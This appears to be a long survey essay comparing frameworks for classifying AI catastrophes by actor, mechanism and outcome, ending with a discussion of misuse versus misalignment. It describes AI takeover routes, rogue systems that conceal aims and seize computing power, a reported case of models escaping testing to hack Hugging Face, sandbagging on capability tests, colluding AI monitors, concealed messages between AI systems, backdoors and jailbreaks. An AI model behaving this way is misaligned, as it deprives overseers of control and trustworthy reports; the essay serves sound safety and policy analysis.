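
Some of these placements are debatable. An executive who sincerely believed that the coup would benefit everyone might not count as intending harm, and Critch and Russell's questions would then lead to "willful indifference". Grey and Segerie classify power concentration itself as a systemic risk, so they would put the coup under misuse and the resulting monopoly of power under systemic risk.

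### Someone to stop or hold liable

The main advantage of the actor axis is that it shows where to aim prevention. Turchin and Denkenberger chose agency as a dimension for this reason, with scientists, nation states, society as a whole and the AI itself as the possible targets. A regulator who knows that the danger comes from a company's leadership can require outside oversight of that leadership instead of better checks on customers, which would not address the danger. Axios quotes Amodei's conclusion that the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

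A classification used for liability has to identify a person or an organisation. Naming the AI system as the cause helps an engineer who wants to correct the system, but it leaves an injured person with nobody to sue. Critch and Russell's questions are more useful for liability because they concern people and what those people expected and intended. A court would still need other sources to identify negligent operators and malicious customers.

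Being answerable for past harm is also different from having a duty to prevent future harm. Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. One expert warned that assigning responsibility to affected people, who have little power to reduce the risk, would misplace accountability. A regulator can therefore be responsible for preventing a catastrophe without being listed among the actors who might cause it.

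### Lone attackers, states and crowds

A single category for human wrongdoers groups together actors with very different capabilities. Turchin and Denkenberger's "human terror" column includes hackers, nation states and members of doomsday cults. Grey and Segerie's misuse category covers individuals, corporations and states. A lone attacker probably needs someone else's model, so its developer can refuse access or report suspicious requests. A state with its own laboratories can train a model without anyone's permission, and its officials don't have to worry about being arrested by their own police.

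Critch and Russell separate criminals from states, which is useful because they propose different technical measures for each. Against criminals, they suggest research into encryption that would scramble a program so that nobody could remove its safety checks. They say such methods are still too inefficient to be practical but could also stop states without strong AI laboratories. For more capable states, they suggest reducing the incentives for war, for example with AI systems that help two countries draft a treaty both can accept, though they call this "a long shot".

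Even criminals and states can be hard to tell apart. A president who uses the army's AI systems to cancel an election is acting through the government but violating its constitution. Critch and Russell's last question is whether the creators are acting on behalf of a government body, which has no clear answer if the country is divided over who the government is.

Harm that no single actor causes is a more serious problem for this axis. Critch and Russell describe a "production web", in which companies adopt AI managers because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. Automated mines, factories and freight companies come to trade mainly with one another. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people depend on them too heavily to shut them down safely. Each company had a good reason for each step, and removing any one company would have made little difference.

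Every framework discussed here has a category for such cases. Shah and colleagues call them structural, Grey and Segerie systemic, Turchin and Denkenberger the interaction of agents, and Critch and Russell diffusion of responsibility. These categories partly serve to hold whatever the others miss. Critch and Russell describe theirs as a hedge in case their other five types are not exhaustive. Such a category can include both a stock-market crash and the gradual loss of human control, which have little in common except that no single party is to blame.

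Chin avoids some of this by classifying risks in two ways. "Entity" records whether a risk comes from humans, AI systems or both, and "polarity" records whether one agent or several produce it. An arms race between governments and a runaway market of automated companies would both be multi-agent risks, but the first would come from humans and the second mostly from AI systems. Chin recommends mapping the interactions between agents in multi-agent cases, whether the agents are humans, AI systems or both.

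For the production web, Critch and Russell propose one or more institutions that would monitor computing and communications worldwide for harmful patterns that no company could notice alone. They leave open whether the public, government agencies, an international organisation or a standards body should see the results.

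## Sorting by mechanism: how the harm comes about

The mechanism axis sorts catastrophes by the sequence of steps that leads to harm. Critch and Russell's production web, for example, has no single culprit, but its steps follow a definite order. Someone who knows that order can look for a step to interrupt, even if nobody meant harm.

### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, built a general scheme for extinction risks, from asteroids to AI. They divide the route to extinction into three stages, each with a defence that could stop it, and give every risk one class per stage:

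- *Origin* is how the harm begins, and the defence is prevention. Some risks are natural. The rest differ by whether few or many people set them off, and by whether those people failed to foresee the harm, foresaw it or intended it. For small groups, the classes are "unseen", "accident" and "malicious".
- *Scaling* is how the harm becomes a global catastrophe, and the defence is response. An asteroid strike is "large" from the start. A nuclear war grows by "leverage", since a few people can trigger it, while an epidemic is "cascading" because it grows in many small steps.
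- *Endgame* is how a global catastrophe finishes humanity off, and the defence is resilience. It may be everywhere at once, travel with people as a virus does, or involve somebody who hunts down the survivors ("agency"). It may also ruin the environment or destroy an ability that people need in the long run.

One of their examples is an AI system that unexpectedly learns to improve itself very fast and kills everyone so that nobody can interfere with its goals. The stages point to different safeguards:

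| Stage | Class | Reason | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Unseen | A small group triggers the harm without knowing of the danger | Regular searches for unknown risks; organisations in which warnings reach decision-makers |
| Scaling | Leverage | A single advance in the algorithm makes the system vastly more dangerous | Finding the point of leverage in advance and concentrating the response there |
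| Endgame | Agency | The system deliberately tries to reach everyone | Isolated, self-sufficient and permanently staffed refuges |

The refuges would probably help less against this system than against a virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a deliberate killer can anticipate survival plans and respond to them.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express the chance of extinction from a risk as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. Suppose the values for the AI system are 10%, 50% and 80%, which gives a 4% chance of extinction. Halving any one of them would halve the total. But cutting *c* by five percentage points would reduce the total to 2%, while cutting *e* by five points would only reduce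 it to 3.75%. They therefore advise planners to look for the probability they can halve most often with the money available. With a large budget, they expect the best plan to include all three defences, because each becomes more expensive to improve once the easy measures are in place. They did not model how a measure at one stage affects the other stages. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment.

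A risk's class can change as people learn more about it. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI scenario "unseen" because they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. Developers now plan for AI systems that knowingly cause harm, as Shah and colleagues' work at Google DeepMind shows. A company that triggered the same scenario today would have foreseen the possibility, so its origin would be closer to "accident". Recommended ways to prevent accidents include fail-safe designs and, in some cases, giving up the technology.

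The scheme also brings back the intent axis, since its classes for origin depend partly on what people knew and wanted. The blackout from the opening example would count as malicious in origin, because the manager was trying to do damage even though he didn't want anyone to die, and as cascading in growth, because the failure spread from one region to the next. One of the paper's recommendations for cascades is not to keep the plans for a power cut on computers, which would apply directly here.

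### Four sources that can form one chain

Hendrycks and colleagues define each of their four categories by a different criterion, as the labels "intentional", "environmental", "accidental" and "internal" suggest. "Malicious use" is defined by a motive, "AI race" by the situation developers are in, "organisational risks" by weaknesses inside a company or laboratory, and "rogue AIs" by the kind of system that does the harm. These criteria are not mutually exclusive, so a single catastrophe can involve all four.

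Even the first category, malicious use, is not purely about motive. Its section includes a research team, reckless at worst, that openly releases a biology model in the hope of saving lives and so makes it available to anyone who wants to build a weapon.

Suppose that two companies are racing to release a more capable system. One of them treats general improvements in its model as progress on safety and cancels an outside audit. It then releases a system that conceals its aims and seizes computing power that its developers can't take back. The race caused the lapse, and the lapse let the AI go rogue. A sorter could defend any of three categories, and the choice would affect the remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the following measures:

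- Against races, they suggest safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.
- Against organisational risks, they suggest internal and external audits, several layers of defence and strong information security.
- Against rogue AIs, they suggest technical research on keeping systems under control.

Classifying the case by its most immediate cause would assign it to technical researchers. They might prevent this catastrophe, but the race would still push companies into other lapses. If the race were treated as the mechanism instead, the case would go to regulators and diplomats, whose agreements could take years, although one audit might have stopped the release.

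The four sources work better as positions in a causal chain than as separate categories. In this example, the race creates the pressure, the cancelled audit is a failed safeguard, and the rogue system is what the safeguard should have stopped. If the catastrophe needed all three, removing any one would have prevented it, so an analyst who has to pick a single category misses two of the three places to intervene.

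### Sudden, accumulating and gradual routes

Routes to catastrophe also differ in speed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" with "accumulative" risk. Both end in human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.

A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent system. In a well-known thought experiment, such a system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power to help with the task, the added power makes it better at acquiring more, and people become less and less able to intervene. An accumulative catastrophe begins with many AI systems that each cause limited damage in particular parts of society. The damage adds up and weakens society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes permanent collapse.

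Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

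Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but since economies and supply chains largely recovered, it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse.

The distinction is still useful for policy. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls against decisive risk, similar to those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. An agency that monitored only the most advanced laboratories could miss damage building up from ordinary products.

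But tempo doesn't divide cases cleanly, because the accumulative scenario also ends suddenly. Its trigger is an orchestrated attack, which would count as misuse on the intent axis.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no trigger. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
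2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as harmful but profitable business. AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
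5. Loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. People eventually can't command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to stay alive.

The economy is one example of how the third step might work. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and they would lose influence as consumers too. Competition would push firms to give up close human oversight, as in the production web. Output could grow rapidly throughout, making the loss of influence harder to notice.

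States could also come to depend less on their citizens. Governments funded by oil revenue rely less on taxing their citizens and can be less responsive to them, and taxes on AI profits could have a similar effect. Automated armies and police forces would weaken another check on governments and make a coup easier.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that obvious remedies may move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost work to AI, people come to depend on the state just as it depends less on them. The process could happen without any AI system scheming or seizing power, because people and institutions would only be following their own incentives. Making each system do what its owner wants would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

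They propose four kinds of response:

- measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make
- limiting AI's influence through compulsory human oversight or taxes on AI revenue
- strengthening human influence, for instance with faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that represent people's interests
- basic research on how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests

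They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind one that did not. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Chin, who treats this route and Kasirzadeh's as one risk, thinks much of the work lies in managing how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process, such as protest or political conflict. If they included these, a route might branch, reverse or jump.

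The objection is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, and explain why each would lose force as AI replaced workers and helped governments predict unrest. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But explaining why resistance would fail late in the process doesn't show that it would fail early, while companies still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. The gradual route to catastrophe depends heavily on people failing to recognise the danger, or to act on it, while they still have that leverage.

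### What each route depends on

A catastrophe can also be broken down by the conditions that make it possible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, distinguish four routes and list the variables on which each depends. Three variables appear in every route: how capable the AI system is, how much access it has to the outside world, and how weak the safeguards are. The others differ:

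| Route | Additional variables |
|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | Autonomy, persistence, strategic competence, degree of misalignment |
| Misuse | Severity of the harmful use |
| Organisational failure | Vulnerability of the organisation |
| Competitive deployment | Pressure to compete and deploy |

The list helps show which safeguards fit which route. Requiring human approval for each action reduces a system's autonomy, which is directly relevant to misalignment, but it would do little to stop a terrorist who only wants answers to questions. Restricting access and strengthening safeguards could help on all four routes. These are only suggestions about where to look, because Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a variable not listed for a route may still matter there.

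The term "failure-mode analysis" comes from engineering, where analysts often score each possible failure by how likely it is and how easy it is to detect. Sienicki and Sienicki say they do not assign calibrated scores or estimate the probability of extinction. They give a function that combines the four routes into an overall score, but call it a placeholder because the routes can overlap and influence one another. Readers can therefore use the framework to see what evidence an argument about one route needs, but not to determine which route is most dangerous.

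They are stricter than many writers about what counts as evidence, and require separate support for each step from a local failure to a permanent loss. Proof that AI could cause severe disruption does not establish that people could never recover, and neither does a failure to recover by a certain date. By this standard, Kasirzadeh's scenario still needs an account of why the survivors could not rebuild.

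Sienicki and Sienicki also give gradual disempowerment a separate place in their calculation. They add the chance of an existential outcome with a civilisation-scale catastrophe to the chance of one without, and gradual disempowerment can belong to the second part. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula has no such part, because it covers only extinction and begins with a catastrophe. A planner who relied on it could neglect a future in which people survive in comfort but have permanently lost control.

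### Missing culprits, unknown routes and merging routes

A description of a mechanism can make decisions look like natural events. "AI replaces human labour" leaves out the managers who decided to replace their staff, and a court or regulator would need to know who they were. The prospect of blame also affects the mechanism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that it encourages people to avoid creating risks, but also to hide them, which can make a disaster worse. An inquiry that traced the causes without assigning blame might get franker answers, but someone else would then have to decide who was liable.

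No list of mechanisms can include a route that nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that they list only the malicious uses they can foresee, and that AI might help to create dangerous technologies nobody can yet imagine. Jedlička proposes a route that most lists lack, in which the expectation of very advanced AI causes a social upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, where customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

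Dividing catastrophes by stage handles unforeseen harms better than listing causes does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include classes for harms that nobody foresaw, such as those from asbestos, which people used widely before they learned that it damaged health. These classes don't identify the next such harm, but some defences work without that knowledge. Stored food can help survivors whether a war, an epidemic or an AI system caused the shortage.

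Separate routes to harm can also combine. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion forced pilots to taxi on the runway used for take-off. A list that separates terrorism from accidents would have no obvious place for the collision, which required both. AI routes could combine in the same way, which makes it harder to add up their probabilities.

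Two failures can coincide even when neither causes the other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems may fail together because they share a model or infrastructure. Safeguards may fail together for the same reason. A hospital and a power company may each have a sound emergency plan, but if both plans rely on the same telephone network, one fault could disable both.

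## Sorting by outcome: what is lost

Outcome lists set aside the question of how a catastrophe comes about. The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, drew up an early list of this kind. It covers only existential risks:

- *Bangs*: a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life.
- *Crunches*: human life continues, but people can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's term for a society of beings whose minds and bodies technology has greatly enhanced.
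- *Shrieks*: some form of posthumanity arises, but it achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- *Whimpers*: a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything that we value.

A badly programmed superintelligence appears under two of these headings, bangs and shrieks. It causes a bang if it turns the whole solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who posed it. If it instead takes over and builds a posthuman world around its faulty goals, the result is a shriek. An outcome list should separate these cases because the same cause can lead to different outcomes.

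The list does not sort purely by outcome, because a bang also has to be sudden. A slow extinction that is complete before humanity reaches posthumanity therefore has no obvious place in it.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced speed with a milestone. "Technological maturity" means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The new list has four classes:

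| Class | Definition | An AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A terrorist uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone, and the remaining AI systems stop when the power plants fail |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A world government uses AI surveillance to block new technology and crush every revolt |
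| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that loses most of the possible value and that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events permanently ruin | A flourishing, mature civilisation builds a new AI system that destroys it |

The unconscious machines are Bostrom's example, and the world government is adapted from another of his. The first and last cases are invented for illustration. Bostrom gives no AI example of subsequent ruination, and suggests that its main source might be hostile outsiders such as extraterrestrials.

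A reader can apply the list by first asking whether humanity reached maturity, then whether it survived (if it did not reach maturity) or whether its prospects were good at that point (if it did). This keeps the classes nearly exclusive, but stagnation can overlap with extinction because a stagnant humanity will presumably die out one day. Bostrom classes a seemingly endless cycle of collapse and recovery as stagnation even though he expects it to end in extinction, and he doesn't say how soon humanity must die out for the outcome to count as extinction instead.

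Bostrom's definition of "humanity" covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including machines that can develop science and culture. An AI system that killed every human and went on to build an advanced civilisation would therefore not cause "human extinction" in his sense. The outcome would be a flawed realization if the machines' future was worth little.

That proviso requires a value judgment. Bostrom says he defines extinction and stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, while the other two classes depend on what is good. Two people could agree on every fact about a machine civilisation and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Bostrom advises treating such a future as a risk if people can reasonably judge that it might be terrible. This is sensible advice for deciding whether to prevent that future, but it does not settle how to classify it.

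### Final state, size and domain

Bostrom's classes describe the final state of humanity. Other outcome lists sort by the size of the loss or by the domain harmed, such as health, computer networks or infrastructure. Those lists can classify the invented blackout by its size (several hundred thousand deaths) or its domain (infrastructure), but it fits none of Bostrom's classes because civilisation would recover.

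Catastrophes can also rank differently by size than by final state. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. In a world of eight billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. Bostrom estimates that at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives could be at stake if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, so a count of present deaths alone would leave out most of the loss that concerns him.

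### A size threshold joined to a list of causes

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, uses a much lower threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

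The casualty threshold in SB 53 was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 casualties, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Chin, like Koessler and Schuett, gives the example of several million deaths, which is tens of thousands of times SB 53's figure. Two people could therefore give very different estimates of the chance of an "AI catastrophe" only because they use different thresholds.

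The loss alone is not enough under SB 53. It has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
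- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore combines an outcome with a list of mechanisms. The blackout would probably qualify if the agent ran on a frontier model, since the agent attacked the grid without supervision. If the manager had closely directed the whole attack, with the model following his instructions, the same people would have died, but the case would probably fall outside the definition. The requirement of a single incident also excludes harm that builds up over years.

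The definition names mechanisms as well as an outcome, so a developer can test whether a model helps with weapons or evades control. "More than 50 deaths" on its own would not indicate what to test. But like any list of mechanisms, the definition omits causes that nobody foresaw. The law requires a yearly review of what counts as a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of what counts as a "catastrophic risk".

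Near misses also pose a problem for definitions based on loss. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law, then asked the state to strengthen it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the hack and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considered that a mistake.

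SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three involve a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody can be an important warning without meeting any of these conditions.

### Domains and their loss distributions

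Insurers often need to know what kind of thing a catastrophe would damage. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) give four example categories: disrupted infrastructure such as transport, compromised energy systems, biological risks and military escalation. They argue that each may have its own loss distribution, which is how likely losses of different sizes are.

The analysis starts with a standard insurance model, which separates how often catastrophes happen from how much each one costs. If λ is the average number of catastrophes per year and ξ is the average loss from one, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. The variance of the yearly loss, which measures how much it varies around that average, is λ × (σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of the loss from a single catastrophe.

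The domain matters because catastrophes with the same expected loss can differ in how much their losses vary from year to year. Suppose, using invented figures, that grid failures happen once every ten years on average and always cost $20 billion, while engineered pandemics happen once every thousand years on average and always cost $2 trillion. Each has an expected loss of $2 billion a year, but the standard deviation is about $6 billion for grid failures and $63 billion for pandemics. An insurer could perhaps cover a grid failure from its reserves, but would probably need government backing for a pandemic.

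Carpenter and colleagues do not know the real distributions and can't estimate them from past losses, because most of the catastrophes have never happened. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that experienced underwriters separately estimate each scenario's probability and cost. Decision-makers would combine the estimates, and the teams would then repeat the process with new scenarios. The case for separate distributions is plausible, but it is based on differences between the domains and not yet on measured AI losses.

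Causes can also matter within a domain. A software fault might cut the power on any day, whereas a saboteur can wait for the coldest week of the year. Grid failures due to sabotage could therefore cost more on average than those due to faults, and an insurer that used one loss distribution for both would misjudge each.

### One loss with three causes

Most people could permanently lose any say over how society works because a misaligned AI system took power, because a small group used AI to stage a coup, or because AI slowly displaced people from the economy and government until nobody needed their consent.

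Bostrom's lists treat these routes differently. In 2002 he put both a takeover by a flawed superintelligence and rule by a small group that controls the first superintelligence under shrieks. Slow displacement most resembles his main example of a whimper. In that example, digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly, and those that spend resources on anything unproductive lose out to those that don't, so competition gradually removes play, leisure and perhaps consciousness.

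If civilisation reaches technological maturity in each case and most of its potential value is lost, the 2013 list puts all three under flawed realization. The newer list is a purer outcome list, and for that reason gives less guidance on prevention:

| Route | 2002 class | 2013 class | Possible prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Shriek | Flawed realization | Better training, testing and containment of AI systems |
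| Coup by people using AI | Shriek | Flawed realization | Outside oversight of those who command the systems |
| Slow displacement | Whimper | Flawed realization | Taxes and rules that preserve people's economic and political influence |

These measures can work against each other. An AI system that always obeys its owner would be less likely to take over, but more useful for a coup. Against the slow route, Bostrom suggests that the only defence may be a single highest authority, which could tax the most ruthless competitors to protect everyone else. Anyone planning a coup would want to capture that authority. In 2013, Bostrom acknowledged that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone could end in permanent stagnation or a flawed realization under a repressive regime. A planner who treated "loss of popular control" as a single category could easily fund a remedy for one route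 that made another more likely.

### Planning for a loss without knowing its cause

Defenders of the outcome axis can reply that prevention is only part of managing AI catastrophe. Recovery, resilience and compensation depend largely on what people have lost, and planners can prepare for a loss without knowing who or what will cause it.

Carpenter and colleagues open with a request from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time and the wind direction, but not the culprit. Insurers could still estimate property damage, business interruption costs and medical claims from workers in the area.

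The exercise covered the size of the loss but not its probability. To estimate how often such bombs might go off, an underwriter would have to consider who wants to build one and how they would obtain the caesium. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want scenarios with plenty of causal detail, including actions that could have prevented the harm. In their model, planners can often estimate ξ from the loss alone, but they need to know the cause to estimate λ.

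The cause can also matter after the event. Engineers restoring a power grid need to know whether an AI agent still has access to its controls. Insurance payouts may also depend on the cause, since terrorism insurance does not necessarily cover a software fault.

The reply is strongest for losses near SB 53's threshold, from which society can recover. Nobody could compensate anyone for human extinction, and a population that had permanently lost control could not simply carry out its recovery plan. Bostrom similarly warns that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time.

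Preparation can still keep a large disaster from becoming permanent. According to Bostrom, one reason survivors might never rebuild is that earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. He suggests that a good record of existing technology could make rebuilding easier. Like stored food, such a record would help whatever the cause of the disaster.

### Loss of control as cause and as result

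"Loss of control" appears in some lists as a cause of harm and in others as the harm itself. A reader can tell which meaning a list uses by asking whether the event would still count as a catastrophe under that list if nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged afterwards.

SB 53 treats loss of control as a cause of harm, not as a catastrophe in itself. A model that evades control poses a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to the specified casualties or property losses. A separate clause makes loss of control a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. For Bostrom, a permanent loss of human control could be a catastrophe if it destroyed most of humanity's potential, even if everyone lived in comfort.

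Chin's list is harder to interpret. Like the European Union's code of practice, it places loss of control beside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it separates sudden from gradual loss of control. But Chin defines catastrophe to include severe disruption of the global social and political order as well as mass death, so loss of control could be either a cause of catastrophe or a catastrophe in itself.

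The two meanings also concern control over different things. SB 53 is about a developer's or user's control over a model, whereas Bostrom worries about humanity losing control over its future. Either loss can happen without the other. OpenAI lost control of its models when they hacked Hugging Face, without humanity losing control of its future. In a successful coup with obedient AI, the plotters would have full control of their models while everyone else lost control of the government. A list that uses the phrase should specify who loses control of what.

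## Deciding cases between misuse and misalignment

A forger who uses an image editor makes each change himself, so nobody asks whether the editor had aims of its own. But a person may be able to misuse an AI agent just by giving it an order. Suppose a user tells an agent to steal $10 million from a bank. The agent finds a weakness in the bank's software, writes code to exploit it and moves the money through a series of accounts. An agent raising money for a goal nobody had given it could take the same steps. Investigators with only the bank's records might be unable to tell the two cases apart.

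In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He pointed out that the other speakers at the event disagreed on whether there were three types of AI risk or four, but all of them included these two. He expects the two to look much the same in an agent "except for the very first bit", which may not be the right basis for sorting threats.

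Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, had already questioned the distinction for a different reason. In her example, Bob suspects that AI systems that plan business strategy will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one because his business would struggle without it. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping many 21st-century businesses thriving. Bob chose this outcome knowingly, but the strange values it satisfies are the AI systems'. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both a human misuser and a misaligned AI. "Misuser" is a stretch, because Bob accepts the harm without aiming at it. Still, his case would remain mixed even if investigators knew everything about it, whereas better evidence could settle who was behind the bank theft.

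### Shared and separate safeguards

Ngo's technical argument is that a developer who tries hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the work that misalignment requires. He pairs problems from the two sides:

- *Monitoring.* Developers want to watch what users ask for and what models do, and much of the equipment is the same.
- *Hidden changes of behaviour.* A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that only certain inputs set off. A deceptively aligned model behaves well until some situation leads it to pursue a different aim. In both cases, developers have to find the inputs that would radically change what the model does.
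- *Harmful inputs.* A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and a human usually writes it. AI systems might also pass one another concealed messages, in which case one AI would be supplying the input that makes another misbehave.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep misuse and misalignment apart because, in their view, safeguards against bad human actors "vary significantly" from those against bad AI actors. For mixed cases, such as a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal, they say future work should also consider measures designed for the combination. These might be necessary because the criminal need not be a customer, so a developer that vets its customers might never come across him.

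Taking the main safeguards one at a time gives each side part of the argument:

| Safeguard | Against a human misuser | Against a misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting customers | Keeps dangerous capabilities from suspicious people | Does little, because the system can cause harm while working for an honest customer |
| Threat of punishment | Deters people who have something to lose | Has no established equivalent |
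| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Blocks many direct requests | Does little about harm that nobody requested |
| Correcting the goals that training produces | Does little if the model still obeys harmful orders | Addresses the cause |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Shows how much the model could help an attacker | Shows how much harm the model could do by itself |
| Securing the model's weights | Hinders thieves | Hinders a system that tries to copy itself elsewhere |
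| Monitoring and limiting the system's actions | Can stop an attack in progress | Can stop an attack in progress |
| Repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure | Makes attacks harder | Makes attacks harder |

The last four rows support Ngo, although even there the details differ. Developers increasingly use AI systems as monitors. A misaligned monitor might collude with another AI system by not reporting it, so Shah and colleagues want any argument for relying on monitors to account for this possibility. A human attacker can't normally count on a monitor's help.

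Capability tests have a similar complication. A developer could argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause severe harm, no matter who intends it. But a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on the test, so the testers have to check that it is not hiding what it can do.

Developers also use related methods to test their defences against misuse and misalignment. For misuse, a "red team" plays the part of a malicious user and tries to get past the safeguards. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues describe a "control evaluation", in which testers instruct or retrain the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a real attack and see how far it gets. One team could run both tests, but a good result on one wouldn't establish safety against the other risk.

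The row about correcting goals depends on whose wishes the model learns to follow. One technique has two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge can reward the better answer without spotting every flaw alone. If the judge rewards obedience to the user, the model could become more dependable at helping users do harm. If the judge also rewards refusing harmful orders, the same technique would help against misuse. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a post that introduces Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report, regards a model that has some notion of a good purpose, and would resist attempts to subvert it, as one of the key defences against misuse.

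Experiments suggest that obeying bad people and behaving badly unprompted are separate properties of a model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The figure was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

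They then compared these models with models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code typically continued to refuse such requests, but gave harmful advice in response to harmless questions. The models trained to comply helped with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. Counting refusals alone could therefore have missed the misaligned models, just as asking only harmless questions could have missed the compliant ones.

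This is good evidence against merging the two problems entirely. But another experiment by Betley and colleagues supports Ngo. They produced models that gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the user's message. Such a model has both a backdoor and broad misalignment, so a method that found the trigger would uncover both.

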